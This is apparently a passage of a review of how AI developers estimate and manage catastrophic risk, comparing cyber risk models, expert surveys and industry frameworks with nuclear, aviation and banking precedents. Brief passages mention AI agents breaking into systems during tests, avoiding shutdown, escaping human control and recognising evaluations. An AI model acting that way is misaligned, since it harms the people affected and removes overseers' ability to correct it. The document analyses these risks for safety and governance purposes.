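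SaferAI had too few human experts to cover all nine scenarios. It approached 43 and nine accepted. A single scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses, required about 50 estimates from each of them, with ranges and reasons. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different cybersecurity experts, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

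The researchers could compare human experts with AI-simulated ones on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

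In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected loss was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than with no AI. It was lower in the other two, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large companies, where the simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But the drop was partly an artefact, because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, leaving out rare but very large losses. If a baseline includes a 1% chance of a $1 billion loss, removing that possibility lowers the expected loss by $10 million even if AI changes nothing.

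Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but think the results can help with comparisons, such as which defences to improve first. This is reasonable if the same kind of error affects all the options equally. But the two scenarios in which risk fell show that errors can differ between scenarios, and that even the direction of an estimated change may be wrong.

Using an AI model to estimate how much AI models help criminals is also circular. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less danger from a more capable model, even though the instructions said it could do everything the weaker one could. The human experts made odd mistakes too. One gave an estimate only a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline. But one model played all five simulated experts, so they may share mistakes that would likely differ among the nine people.

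Totals like these could be too high or too low. Analysts can model only some of the possible attacks, which pushes the totals down. Participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues argued that estimates from current methods in general are a minimum for this reason. But SaferAI's models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to AI and that defenders don't respond to the new threat, and both assumptions push the estimates up.

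### Other ways to build the estimate

SaferAI starts from particular attacks, whereas *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from the AI system. Assessors work through four categories: what the system can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and which parts of society it could affect. They trace possible routes forwards from the system to a harm and backwards from the harm. They then put each risk into a band, record their assumptions, and combine the results in a report card.

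This should help assessors notice dangers that nobody has turned into a scenario. The washing-machine firm might never think to model eight separate refunds, but it would find the problem if it asked what harm its agent could do with access to the payment system. The likelihoods still depend on the assessors' judgement. Jackson and colleagues call the approach "robust and defensible", but Wisakanto is one of them. A fairer test would be whether two independent teams put the same system in the same bands.

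The newer *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to judge whether a cyber risk has crossed a set limit. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked events in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. When analysts get new evidence, such as a test result, they can update one part of the diagram and calculate how the other probabilities change. They can also include defences, which SaferAI's models leave out.

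A Bayesian network requires many estimates. An event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of causes. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it's awkward for modeling a contest in which attackers and defenders keep reacting to each other.

### What 272 experts thought

Researchers can also skip the steps and ask experts directly about the final harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. For 18 of 24 types of risk, the average estimated probability of a catastrophe within five years was at least 10%, assuming nobody added AI-specific safeguards. The highest was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, that estimate fell to 12%.

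These numbers are alarming but hard to interpret. The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to society. Valued at $10 million a life, a million deaths would be a loss 100 times the financial threshold, so two experts who both answered 20% could have had very different events in mind.

The 95% confidence interval for the highest estimate, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes uncertainty about the average opinion of experts like these. Asking another 2,000 of them would narrow the interval without bringing the average any closer to the true probability.

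No one can work out the total risk from the separate estimates either. If 18 catastrophes each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). If they were all the same event listed under different names, the chance would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for a combined probability, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated.

Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. They asked about a far worse event, with around 800 million deaths, which accounts for part of the gap. The mix of people who answered the expert survey may account for some of it too. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts had no proven record as forecasters, and that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their peers. The experts also rated only risks in their own specialisms,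 and they disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes.

### The case against putting a number on it

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They say a useful probability needs either a record of similar events or a well-tested theory. A car insurer has records of millions of crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path. An AI catastrophe has no agreed reference class, meaning a set of past events similar enough to be used to estimate a rate. Using new technologies, industrial accidents or invasions by more powerful societies as the reference class would give different estimates.

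That leaves personal judgement, and nobody can check whose judgement is good. If one forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 0.01%, a year without one is consistent with both forecasts. By the 3/n rule, it would take about 300 such years to rule out the higher forecast. A good record of forecasting elections or inflation is only limited evidence that someone can tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk.

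Narayanan and Kapoor also object to false precision, because attaching a percentage to a guess makes it seem more scientific. More detailed models may make this worse. Some participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues doubted that current data justify complicated models, since the extra detail can make a result look accurate even though it depends heavily on poorly supported assumptions.

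These objections are very strong against a single estimate of the probability of extinction this century. They are weaker against a risk model of ransomware, where insurers have claims, police have cases and analysts can compare next year's losses with their estimates. They also don't apply equally to every step of a catastrophe. For example, researchers can study how much an AI model helps novices in a laboratory, but not how many people want to start a pandemic.

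Modellers accept much of this. Jackson and colleagues write that the usual way to validate a risk model is to compare it with what happened, and that for AI catastrophes this would mean waiting for the disaster the model should help prevent. They suggest partial checks instead, such as varying each input to see whether the conclusion changes. These checks can show that a model is fragile, but a stable model can still be wrong.

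### The number hidden in a decision

Supporters of quantification, including Campos and colleagues, reply that a company's choice of safeguards implies a risk tolerance even if the company refuses to estimate the likelihood of harm. That tolerance can sometimes be estimated. Suppose a developer could spend $10 million on a safeguard that would halve the chance of a pandemic costing $10 trillion this year. The safeguard is worth buying if half that chance, multiplied by $10 trillion, is more than $10 million, which is true whenever the chance is above two in a million. A developer that declines to buy the safeguard is therefore acting as if the chance were lower than that.

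The developer may not believe this. It may doubt that the safeguard works, or care only about losses it would have to pay for itself. But its managers would now have to give one of those reasons, and saying that nobody knows the probability would no longer be enough.

This break-even calculation is useful because experts only have to judge whether the chance of harm is above a threshold, which is easier than estimating the chance itself. Experts who can't agree whether it is 1% or 0.01% can agree that both are far above two in a million, and therefore that the safeguard is worth buying. If the safeguard cost $10 billion, the break-even point would be 0.2%, which falls between their estimates, so the calculation wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

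The reply is therefore right that decisions depend on beliefs about probability, but it doesn't make anyone's estimate more accurate. It is a better argument for writing assumptions down than for trusting the result. As a partial compromise for the near term, Campos and colleagues suggest that a company describe the harm in words and give a number only for its probability, such as no more than a 10% chance a year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The company then doesn't have to put a price on a damaged power station, but it still has to estimate the probability, which is usually harder.

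### Deciding without agreed probabilities

Deep uncertainty means that experts can't agree on the possible outcomes or their probabilities. One response is to build several models with different assumptions and compare them. If the annual loss is $5 million in one model and $500 million in another, but the same safeguard prevents the most harm in both, a company can choose the safeguard without deciding which model is right. Jackson and colleagues think this kind of agreement between models may matter more than accurate totals.

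They also suggest averaging the results, as weather forecasters do. But weather forecasters can give more weight to the models that have predicted best, and models of AI catastrophe have no track record. Several models may also agree only because they leave out the same thing.

Analysts who use robust decision making look for a plan that does acceptably well in many possible futures, rather than predicting one future and choosing the best plan for it. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the method, and planners have used it for problems such as managing the Colorado River when nobody can agree how dry the climate will become.

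The analysts begin with a few plans and a wide range of futures, without estimating how likely each future is. They calculate how each plan would perform in each future, look for the conditions in which each plan fails, and improve the plans or choose warning signs that would prompt a change of plan. A real study may use thousands of futures, but the table below uses four, with invented numbers, for a developer whose new model is good at hacking.

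The model would bring the public $100 million of benefits in a year if anyone could use it. Restricting it to vetted customers would keep $60 million of those benefits and allow a twentieth of the extra harm. Withholding it would bring no benefit and no harm. The extra losses in the second and third rows come from the cyberattack example above, and the last row assumes 200 attacks with a 40% chance of success.

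| Extra losses from attacks if anyone can use the model | Open release | Vetted customers only | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +$100 million | +$60 million | 0 |
| $60 million | +$40 million | +$57 million | 0 |
| $140 million | −$40 million | +$53 million | 0 |
| $1,580 million | −$1,480 million | −$19 million | 0 |

The developer can compare the plans by regret, the gap between a plan's result and the best available result in the same future. The largest regret is $1,480 million for open release, $100 million for withholding the model and $40 million for releasing it only to vetted customers. The developer could therefore choose the restricted release without deciding which future is most likely.

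The analysts would then ask what could make that choice a mistake. If more than about a tenth of the extra harm got past the vetting, withholding the model would have the smaller worst regret. So before release, the developer should test how easily a criminal could pose as a vetted customer, which is much easier than predicting the number of attacks next year.

The method still requires some judgement about likelihood, because someone has to choose the futures. If the analysts added a row in which the model caused a $10 trillion pandemic, restricted release would lose about $500 billion and withholding would win easily. If they added a terrible event to every analysis, they would never release anything. So they have to decide whether such a future is plausible enough to include, which is a rough probability judgement. This is easier than choosing between 1% and 0.01%, but people who disagree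 about AI risk will probably disagree about it too.

The example also assumes that withholding the model prevents all the harm. If a competitor were about to release an equally capable model, the last column would need different numbers.

### Matching the method to the evidence

| Harm | Evidence available | Suitable approach |
|---|---|---|
| An agent pays wrong refunds | Thousands of transactions | Count the failures, or use the 3/n rule if there are none |
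| Criminals use AI for ransomware | Incomplete records of past attacks | A quantitative model with ranges, compared each year with actual losses |
| A novice uses AI to make a biological weapon | Studies of some steps, but very few attacks | Rough ranges and break-even calculations |
| A model escapes human control and causes a disaster | Tests and near misses, but no disaster | Robust decision making, together with hazard analysis |

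The kind of estimate needed also depends on the decision. A company choosing between two safeguards only needs to know which one helps more. A regulator deciding whether an AI model is safe enough to release needs a cautious upper estimate of the risk, and Jackson and colleagues warn that risk models covering only some scenarios are poorly suited to providing one.

Some researchers have set aside quantitative modelling of loss of control. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses STPA and related methods to look for weaknesses in how people supervise an AI system. These methods can show a developer what to fix without an estimate of how likely a disaster is, but they can't show how much money the fix is worth.

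A developer can combine the approaches, because even an unprecedented disaster may begin with events that have happened before. Anthropic's first search for break-ins during its cybersecurity tests found them in six of 141,006 runs. The developer can use that as a starting rate for one early step, an agent getting into a real company's systems during a badly configured test. For later steps, such as an agent avoiding shutdown for long enough to do serious damage, the developer has no comparable record and would have to use wide ranges or plan for several possibilities.

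## Does formal risk management work in the industries it comes from?

Nuclear operators, airlines and banks have used formal risk methods for decades, but that doesn't show the methods prevent disasters. In an online discussion, an AI researcher asked whether these frameworks work in other fields, or whether they mostly restate common sense and protect people from blame.

The best reply was that the frameworks separate ideas that AI developers tend to confuse, such as a measurement of risk and the amount of risk a company will accept. A developer that sees a model evaluation as only one possible measurement can use others, such as the number of would-be bioterrorists who get past its filters in a year, and might tighten its safeguards if that number reached five. But when asked for a case in another industry where a framework had prevented such confusion, the person who replied couldn't name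 one, and instead pointed out that basically every industry uses the same concepts. Wide use is weak evidence that the frameworks work, because companies often adopt one to satisfy a regulator, a lender or a customer.

People in computer security have the same doubt. Shostack, in *Risk Is Not a Hammer, and Most Hazards Aren't Nails*, counts more than 200 risk management standards and asks which of them work.

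The ideal test would randomly assign a risk management method to some nuclear plants or oil platforms and compare their accidents with those at the rest. Nobody seems to have done this, so the evidence consists of accident rates, investigations of particular disasters, and statistical studies of companies.

### Nuclear power

The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 nearly ended probabilistic risk assessment, the method it introduced. According to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a review committee praised the approach but called some of the calculations "indefensible". It also complained that the summary used "soothing tones" and left out the uncertainty. The commission accepted these findings early in 1979 and told its staff to use the method with caution.

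Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after it lost coolant through a stuck valve and its operators misread what was happening. The study had identified small coolant leaks and operator errors as significant contributors to risk, and the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* says this restored its credibility. So the study was useful for finding weaknesses even though its totals were unreliable. But its publication more than three years earlier had not prevented the accident.

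Nuclear operators could also learn from events that stopped well short of a meltdown. For a report published in 1982, researchers screened 19,400 event reports from US plants covering 1969 to 1979. They reviewed 529 in detail and found 169 accident precursors, of which they judged 52 significant, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*.

Predicted accident rates for nuclear reactors can be compared with what happened. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) uses a cautious estimate of one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years and one large release of radioactivity per 100,000. The world's reactors had run for 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years.

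| Event | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged core | 1 to 1.5 | 3 to 5 |
| Large release of radioactivity | 0.1 to 0.15 | 2 to 4 |

The actual number of accidents depends on whether the three reactors damaged at Fukushima in 2011 count as one event or three. If accidents happen independently at the predicted rate, the chance of three or more damaged cores was between 8% and 19%, so bad luck is a possible explanation. But the chance of two or more large releases was at most about 1%.

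That comparison is slightly unfair, because the estimates were for light-water reactors, the type common in the West, and one of the releases was at Chernobyl, which used a different Soviet design. Excluding Chernobyl leaves only Fukushima, and by those estimates the chance of at least one such release was roughly 10% to 14%. The estimates were probably too low, but the record can't show by how much.

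Costly nuclear accidents have become less frequent per operating reactor since the 1970s, according to *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015). Risk assessment may have contributed, though operators also improved training and began to share lessons after Three Mile Island. But Fukushima accounts for nearly 60% of the damage from the 174 accidents in the study's database. An analyst adding up the damage in 2010 would have found less than half of that total, despite having more than sixty years of records.

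In 2008, staff at TEPCO, which owned the Fukushima plant, estimated that a tsunami at the site could exceed 15 metres, far higher than the plant was built to withstand. Managers asked for more research and did not build higher defences.

### Aviation

Airlines have the best record. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, has estimated that a passenger's chance of dying in an accident or attack fell by about 97%, from about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

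Much of the improvement in airline safety came from learning after crashes, though nobody can say exactly how much. In December 1974 an airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, and US regulators then required large airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. In 1978 a crew in Portland, Oregon, ran out of fuel while dealing with a landing-gear problem. Airlines later began training junior pilots to speak up and captains to listen. More reliable engines and better simulators also helped, though they had little to do with any particular crash.

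Learning this way requires many flights, a recording of what went wrong, and accidents small enough to learn from. An airliner crash may kill 200 people, but investigators can use what they learn to make the next million flights safer. If a failure could kill millions, even one is too many, so developers would have to learn from near misses or analysis.

Aviation also shows how formal analysis can fail. Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a fault in software that pushed the aircraft's nose down. After a crash in October 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA sent pilots instructions and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second 737 MAX crashed less than five months after the first,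 and the two crashes killed 346 people.

The FAA's estimate and TEPCO's tsunami estimate were both good enough to act on. In each case, analysts gave a serious warning, and the people in charge treated it as a reason to do more work while operations continued. Something uncomfortably similar happened at OpenAI in June and July 2026. Better analysis would not have helped much unless it also changed who could stop operations.

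### Offshore oil

No British offshore installation has had a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since the government began requiring safety cases in 1992. This is only weak evidence that safety cases work, because such disasters were already rare. The British industry had one in about its first 21 years of production, a rate of about 5% a year. At that rate, the industry would have about a one in five chance of going 34 years without another, even if safety cases had no effect.

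The reforms also changed several things at once. The government moved responsibility for offshore safety from its energy department, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive, the general safety regulator. Companies also improved their equipment. If the platforms did become safer, the change of regulator may have contributed as much as the documents the regulator reviews.

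The usual comparison is with the Gulf of Mexico, where the United States relied mainly on detailed rules. The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded there in 2010, killing 11 people. But the US regulator at the time also collected revenue from oil leases, so this comparison can't separate the effect of safety cases from the effect of an independent regulator either.

### A safety case that missed the danger

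In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after fuel reached a very hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft's manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, called that safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the one that destroyed the aircraft, and did not tell its customer how much was unfinished. The ministry's team later rated the fatal hazard "tolerable". The independent adviser, QinetiQ, signed off the work without reading BAE's reports.

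Almost everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so the safety case became an exercise in confirming what they already believed. The people most likely to disagree were the crews and engineers at the aircraft's base, but Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that they had no part in writing the safety case and that very few of them knew it existed.

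This case is the best evidence that formal risk management is just paperwork. In his speech, Haddon-Cave said that safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they gave people a false sense of security. But he also called them invaluable when used properly, and his inquiry concluded that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss. He could hardly test that, but it seems a careful engineer would catch a danger as obvious as fuel next to a pipe at about 400 degrees.

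Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be short, written by the organisation that runs the equipment, and renamed "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the equipment was safe. The government accepted 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations, but not the new name, according to the UK Military Aviation Authority's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014). The government also created that authority, a new regulator, in 2010.

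An inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999 had already heard about problems like those in the Nimrod case: railway companies relied too much on consultants to write their safety cases, and auditors checked the records without asking whether the safety cases were any good. Anthropic's yearly outside check of its procedures has the same limitation as those audits.

### Banks before 2008

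Banks had many of the things SaferAI wants from AI developers, such as chief risk officers, internal auditors, board committees and numerical limits. Many still came close to collapse in 2008, and some collapsed.

One weakness was in how banks measured risk. A common measure, value at risk, is the loss a bank expects to exceed only rarely. If a bank's one-day value at risk is $50 million at the 99% level, it expects to lose more than that on two or three trading days a year. The figure is the same whether the bank would lose $51 million or $5 billion on those days.

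Banks also estimated these figures largely from recent, fairly calm years. In August 2007, Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer said the bank was seeing market moves of 25 standard deviations, several days in a row. Under a normal distribution, even one such day would not be expected in the lifetime of the universe, so the model must have been wrong.

Firms did not always keep to their risk limits, even when the numbers showed a problem. The court-appointed examiner in the Lehman Brothers bankruptcy found that the bank had repeatedly exceeded its limits and had raised them so it could take more risk. A published risk tolerance would not help much if an AI developer could exceed or raise it in the same way.

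Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, makes a deeper criticism in *The risk management of nothing* (2009). He argues that a poor idea of "risk appetite" was part of the intellectual failure behind the crisis. In his account, boards treated risk appetite as a number to set, when it should come out of a continuing argument about values as well as measurements. He also says that ERM follows the "logic of the audit trail", in which each company documents the risks inside its own boundary and nobody confronts how companies depend on one another. In his view, ERM provides limited security at best, and at worst it is the "risk management of nothing".

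The second criticism applies well to AI. Each bank could regard its mortgage securities as safe while all the banks held similar ones, much as two AI developers can each report no marginal risk. A better risk register at either company would not fix that. Power's essay, however, does not measure whether banks with stronger ERM did better or worse than others.

In an earlier paper, he and David Martin, a chief risk officer at an investment firm, argued just as bluntly that ERM at financial institutions doesn't work and could be creating additional risks. But they defined ERM as a purely quantitative approach, according to *Enterprise risk management 'doesn't work'*, so their criticism doesn't obviously apply to fault trees or to a rule about who can stop a test.

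### Does ERM make a company more valuable?

Researchers have mostly tested ERM on insurance companies, which publish a lot of data and are good at pricing risk. They usually measure ERM's effect with Tobin's Q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets.

| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hoyt and Liebenberg | 117 listed US insurers, of which 23 adopted ERM in 1998–2005 | Insurers with ERM were worth about 4% more, or up to 20% more after statistical controls |
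| McShane and colleagues | 82 listed insurers in 2008 | Value rose with better traditional risk management, but not further with ERM |

Hoyt and Liebenberg (2015), in *Evidence of the Value of Enterprise Risk Management*, summarise their 2011 study. They searched company filings and news reports for signs of ERM, then tried to adjust for ways in which the companies adopting it already differed from others, such as being larger.

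The 20% figure is hard to believe. It corresponds to an increase of about 0.20 in Tobin's Q, while the gap between the bottom and top quarters of the sample was 0.17. Adopting ERM would therefore move an insurer from the edge of the bottom quarter into the top one. The estimate is also five times the simple difference, so most of it depends on the statistical model being right. Companies that announce an ERM programme may also be better managed in ways the model doesn't capture.

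McShane, Nair and Rustambekov (2010), in *Does Enterprise Risk Management Increase Firm Value?*, used data from the credit agency Standard & Poor's, which rated insurers' risk management in five categories. They treated the lower three as levels of traditional risk management, in which a company handles each type of risk separately, and the top two as ERM. Firm value rose with the rating up to the third category, but not beyond it. This was during the financial crisis, when good risk management should have mattered most. But only 19 insurers were in the top two categories, and only five of those had the highest rating, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from ERM.

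*Market Reactions to ERM Adoption* reports that most studies in the wider literature find a gain, a few find no effect, and one finds a loss.

None of this measures harm to the public. Suppose an AI developer's new risk department finds that a $10 million safeguard protects only strangers who could never sue the company. Dropping the safeguard would make the company more valuable, so the department would count as a success in a study of this kind. Even a reliable 20% gain in company value would not show whether ERM makes a pandemic less likely.

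### When the methods seem to work

Four conditions seem to separate the better cases from the worse ones: frequent feedback, an independent regulator, liability for harm, and someone with the authority to stop operations. This list is based on a few famous cases whose outcomes are already known, so the conditions are closer to hypotheses than findings.

| Condition | Airlines | Japanese nuclear power before 2011 | Large banks before 2008 | Frontier AI |
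|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent feedback | Yes | Some, but little on large tsunamis | Yes, but mostly from calm years | Yes, for small failures |
| Independent regulator | Mostly | No | Weak | Few powers, mostly new |
| Liability | Yes | Unlimited in law | Limited by bankruptcy and bailouts | Largely untested |
| Authority to stop | Yes, though regulators used it late on the 737 MAX | Yes, but unused | Often only on paper | Mostly inside the company |

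Risk managers need feedback from the conditions that matter. Banks saw their profits and losses every day, more often than almost any other industry, but they learned little about crises from calm years. AI developers have a similar problem when a model recognises that it is being tested. They get plenty of feedback on ordinary misconduct by AI agents, although some of it goes out of date with each new model. The nuclear researchers could screen 19,400 reports because operators had to file them. AI developers have only recently been required to report any incidents, and outsiders still learn mostly what the companies choose to publish.

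The evidence fairly consistently supports independent oversight. On the Nimrod, the manufacturer, the customer and the adviser all wanted the safety case finished. A Japanese parliamentary investigation blamed Fukushima partly on collusion between TEPCO and its regulators. In AI, UK AISI and METR have found things that developers missed, but they generally test models by agreement with the developer and cannot block a release. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission restrict or recall a general-purpose model, but this power is too new to have a track record.

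The evidence for liability is weaker. Japanese law set no limit on nuclear operators' liability for accidents, but TEPCO still put off building higher defences. When the bill exceeded what the company could pay, the state rescued it. Liability probably does more to prevent losses that a company can afford, such as wrong refunds or a single data breach, than to prevent a catastrophe.

The clearest examples concern the authority to stop work. After the first explosion on Piper Alpha, two connected platforms kept producing, and their oil and gas fed the fire. The platforms' managers were slow to shut down without approval from shore. OpenAI's responders were in a similar position on 27 June. The company's newer rule makes pausing the default, which is an improvement, but the company wrote the rule and can change it. A British offshore inspector who finds a risk of serious injury can order the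 work to stop immediately, even if the operator disagrees.

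## Which frameworks and laws join the two approaches, and how do they differ?

British offshore inspectors have the legal power to stop work, while AI developers have mostly followed rules they wrote themselves. Since 2023, however, several groups have written frameworks that combine the developers' tests with established risk management, and since 2025 lawmakers have made parts of this practice legal duties. These frameworks and laws differ mainly in who decides how much risk is too much, whether anyone must quantify it, who checks the work, and what happens when a model exceeds the limit.

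### The Campos framework, step by step

Under SaferAI's 2025 framework, a developer first sets a risk tolerance and then works backwards from it to the safeguards. It might, for example, accept $6 million of expected harm a year from cyberattacks.

Next, the developer builds a risk model, a step-by-step account of how a hazard leads to harm. In the made-up cyberattack example, an AI model raised expected losses by $60 million a year, from $20 million to $80 million. The developer can't observe this increase before release, so it needs a measurable sign of it. Experts might conclude that a model that scores 60% on a certain hacking test would add about that much harm. The test score is then the key risk indicator, and 60% is its threshold.

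Once a model reaches 60%, the safeguards have to prevent 90% of the added harm, because only $6 million of the $60 million may remain. That 90% is the threshold for the key control indicator. The general rule is:

share of harm to prevent = 1 − (tolerance ÷ added harm without safeguards)

| Added harm a year without safeguards | Share the safeguards must prevent | Share that may get through |
|---|---|---|
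| $60 million | 90% | 10% |
| $120 million | 95% | 5% |
| $600 million | 99% | 1% |

Going from 90% to 95% means the safeguards must halve the share of harm they let through, from 10% to 5%.

Campos and colleagues point out that any two of the three values determine the third. If the developer's best safeguards prevent 92% of the harm and its tolerance is $6 million, it can't run a model that would add more than $75 million of harm without safeguards (6 ÷ 0.08). If its next model would add $120 million, the safeguards would leave $9.6 million, which exceeds the tolerance. The framework then requires the developer to stop development until its controls are good enough. Campos and colleagues write that, in practice, developers have few safeguards against the gravest risks, so the main thing they can adjust is the model's capability.

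A developer could also avoid the rule by raising its tolerance to $10 million, much as Lehman Brothers raised its limits. Publishing the tolerance would at least let outsiders see the change.

The framework treats the tolerance as a budget that covers all of a developer's models and risks. A developer that wants to sell a strong coding model might allocate most of the budget to cyber risk and leave less for everything else. If it allocated $4 million of the $6 million to cyberattacks, the safeguards for the $60 million model would have to prevent about 93% of the harm.

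Control indicators come in three kinds. Containment indicators measure how hard it is for someone to steal a model or for the model to escape. Deployment indicators measure how often users get past the safeguards, such as the number of successful attempts a month. Assurance indicators measure the evidence that a model capable of causing harm won't do so. Campos and colleagues suggest, for example, the percentage of a model's components that researchers can reverse engineer. They acknowledged in early 2025 that no assurance process could yet give strong guarantees for large language models.

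Most of this work should happen before the final training run. Developers can roughly predict a large model's abilities from smaller ones, so they can estimate which thresholds it will cross and prepare safeguards in advance. Some safeguards, such as a security upgrade, may take many months.

### Where the calculation is weak

The 90% in the cyberattack example depends on the risk model. In the higher estimate, the AI model added $140 million of harm, so the safeguards would have to prevent about 96% of it. If that estimate were correct, a developer that used the lower one could meet its 90% target exactly and still exceed its tolerance by $8 million a year.

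Campos and colleagues concede that current methods can't rigorously demonstrate that a control threshold keeps risk below the tolerance. They say their example, which links a hacking score of 60% to a particular level of security, is fictional.

The developer's control indicator should measure how often a whole attack fails, because a filter that blocks 92% of requests doesn't prevent 92% of the harm if criminals can keep trying. Testing whole attacks takes much more work than testing single requests.

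There is little public evidence of how the framework by Campos and colleagues performs in use. The OECD lists it in an unvetted catalogue of AI tools, and the entry records no use cases. That is weak evidence that companies don't use the framework, since they could do so without telling the OECD. SaferAI also helped to write G42's policy.

Even so, the framework gives a critic specific things to dispute, such as the $60 million, the 60% or the 92%, while a policy that promises "appropriate safeguards" does not.

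### Red lines, yellow lines and judgement

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a joint framework in July 2025 and a second version a year later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the framework as an example for developers of general-purpose AI to adopt.

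It has two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards and more oversight. A red line is an unacceptable outcome, such as "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", and crossing it can lead to limits on development or release. Based on these lines, a model falls into a green zone for ordinary release, a yellow zone for controlled release, or a red zone for suspension.

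*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models against the first version and found none over a red line, although most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. Those results are now old, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in August 2026 that the risk indices on its separate monitoring platform had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold.

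Unlike the Campos framework, this one doesn't require a probability. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a companion document for models whose parameters anyone can download, gives the latest guidance on how to place a model. Under this guidance, developers consider four factors together: where people will use the model, who might cause harm with it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the first three factors outweigh society's ability to withstand the harm.

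This covers much that a capability threshold leaves out, including the number of likely attackers and the state of society's defences. But it is a "holistic judgment", so two careful teams could put the same model in different zones and neither could show that the other was wrong. The fourth factor is also hard to apply to a model that anyone can download. A country with good hospitals and DNA suppliers that check their orders might withstand misuse that another country couldn't, and the developer can't release the model in only one of them.

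### What open weights do to the calculation

Tse and colleagues, who work at Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, wrote the companion because most safeguards depend on the developer still controlling the model. Once people have downloaded the model, the developer can't filter their requests, close their accounts or take it back.

The Campos calculation shows how publishing a model's weights can push harm past the developer's tolerance. Suppose a model would add $60 million of harm a year without safeguards, and its safeguards prevent 95% of that. The remaining $3 million is within a $6 million tolerance. The developer then publishes the weights, and the people who would cause half of the $60 million use a version with the safeguards removed. The remaining harm is now $31.5 million ($30 million from them and $1.5 million from everyone else), more than five times the tolerance.

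Half may be too low. Tse and colleagues cite research in which further training on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Only one person needs the skill to do this, because others can download the altered copy. Removing dangerous material from the data before training seems to protect for longer, because nobody can restore knowledge the model never had. That protection is also incomplete, because a user can give the model the missing information in a document.

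Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to test a model after trying to remove its safeguards, and to set lower capability thresholds for open models than for closed ones. In the yellow zone, they recommend releasing a model in stages. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, giving access first to security partners and then to more users before publishing the weights. A staged release gives defenders a head start, but it doesn't change the final risk if the developer always ends up publishing the weights.

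The companion has some gaps. It leaves out loss of control because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. It also recommends lighter checks for models well below the level of the best closed ones. This has the usual weakness of marginal risk, because the level that counts as "well below" rises as the best closed models improve, though Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases. Z.AI also helped write the guidance, which it will apply to its own products and which nobody outside the company can enforce.

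### Two American profiles

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* sorts risk work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Two later documents, known as profiles, adapt it to newer AI.

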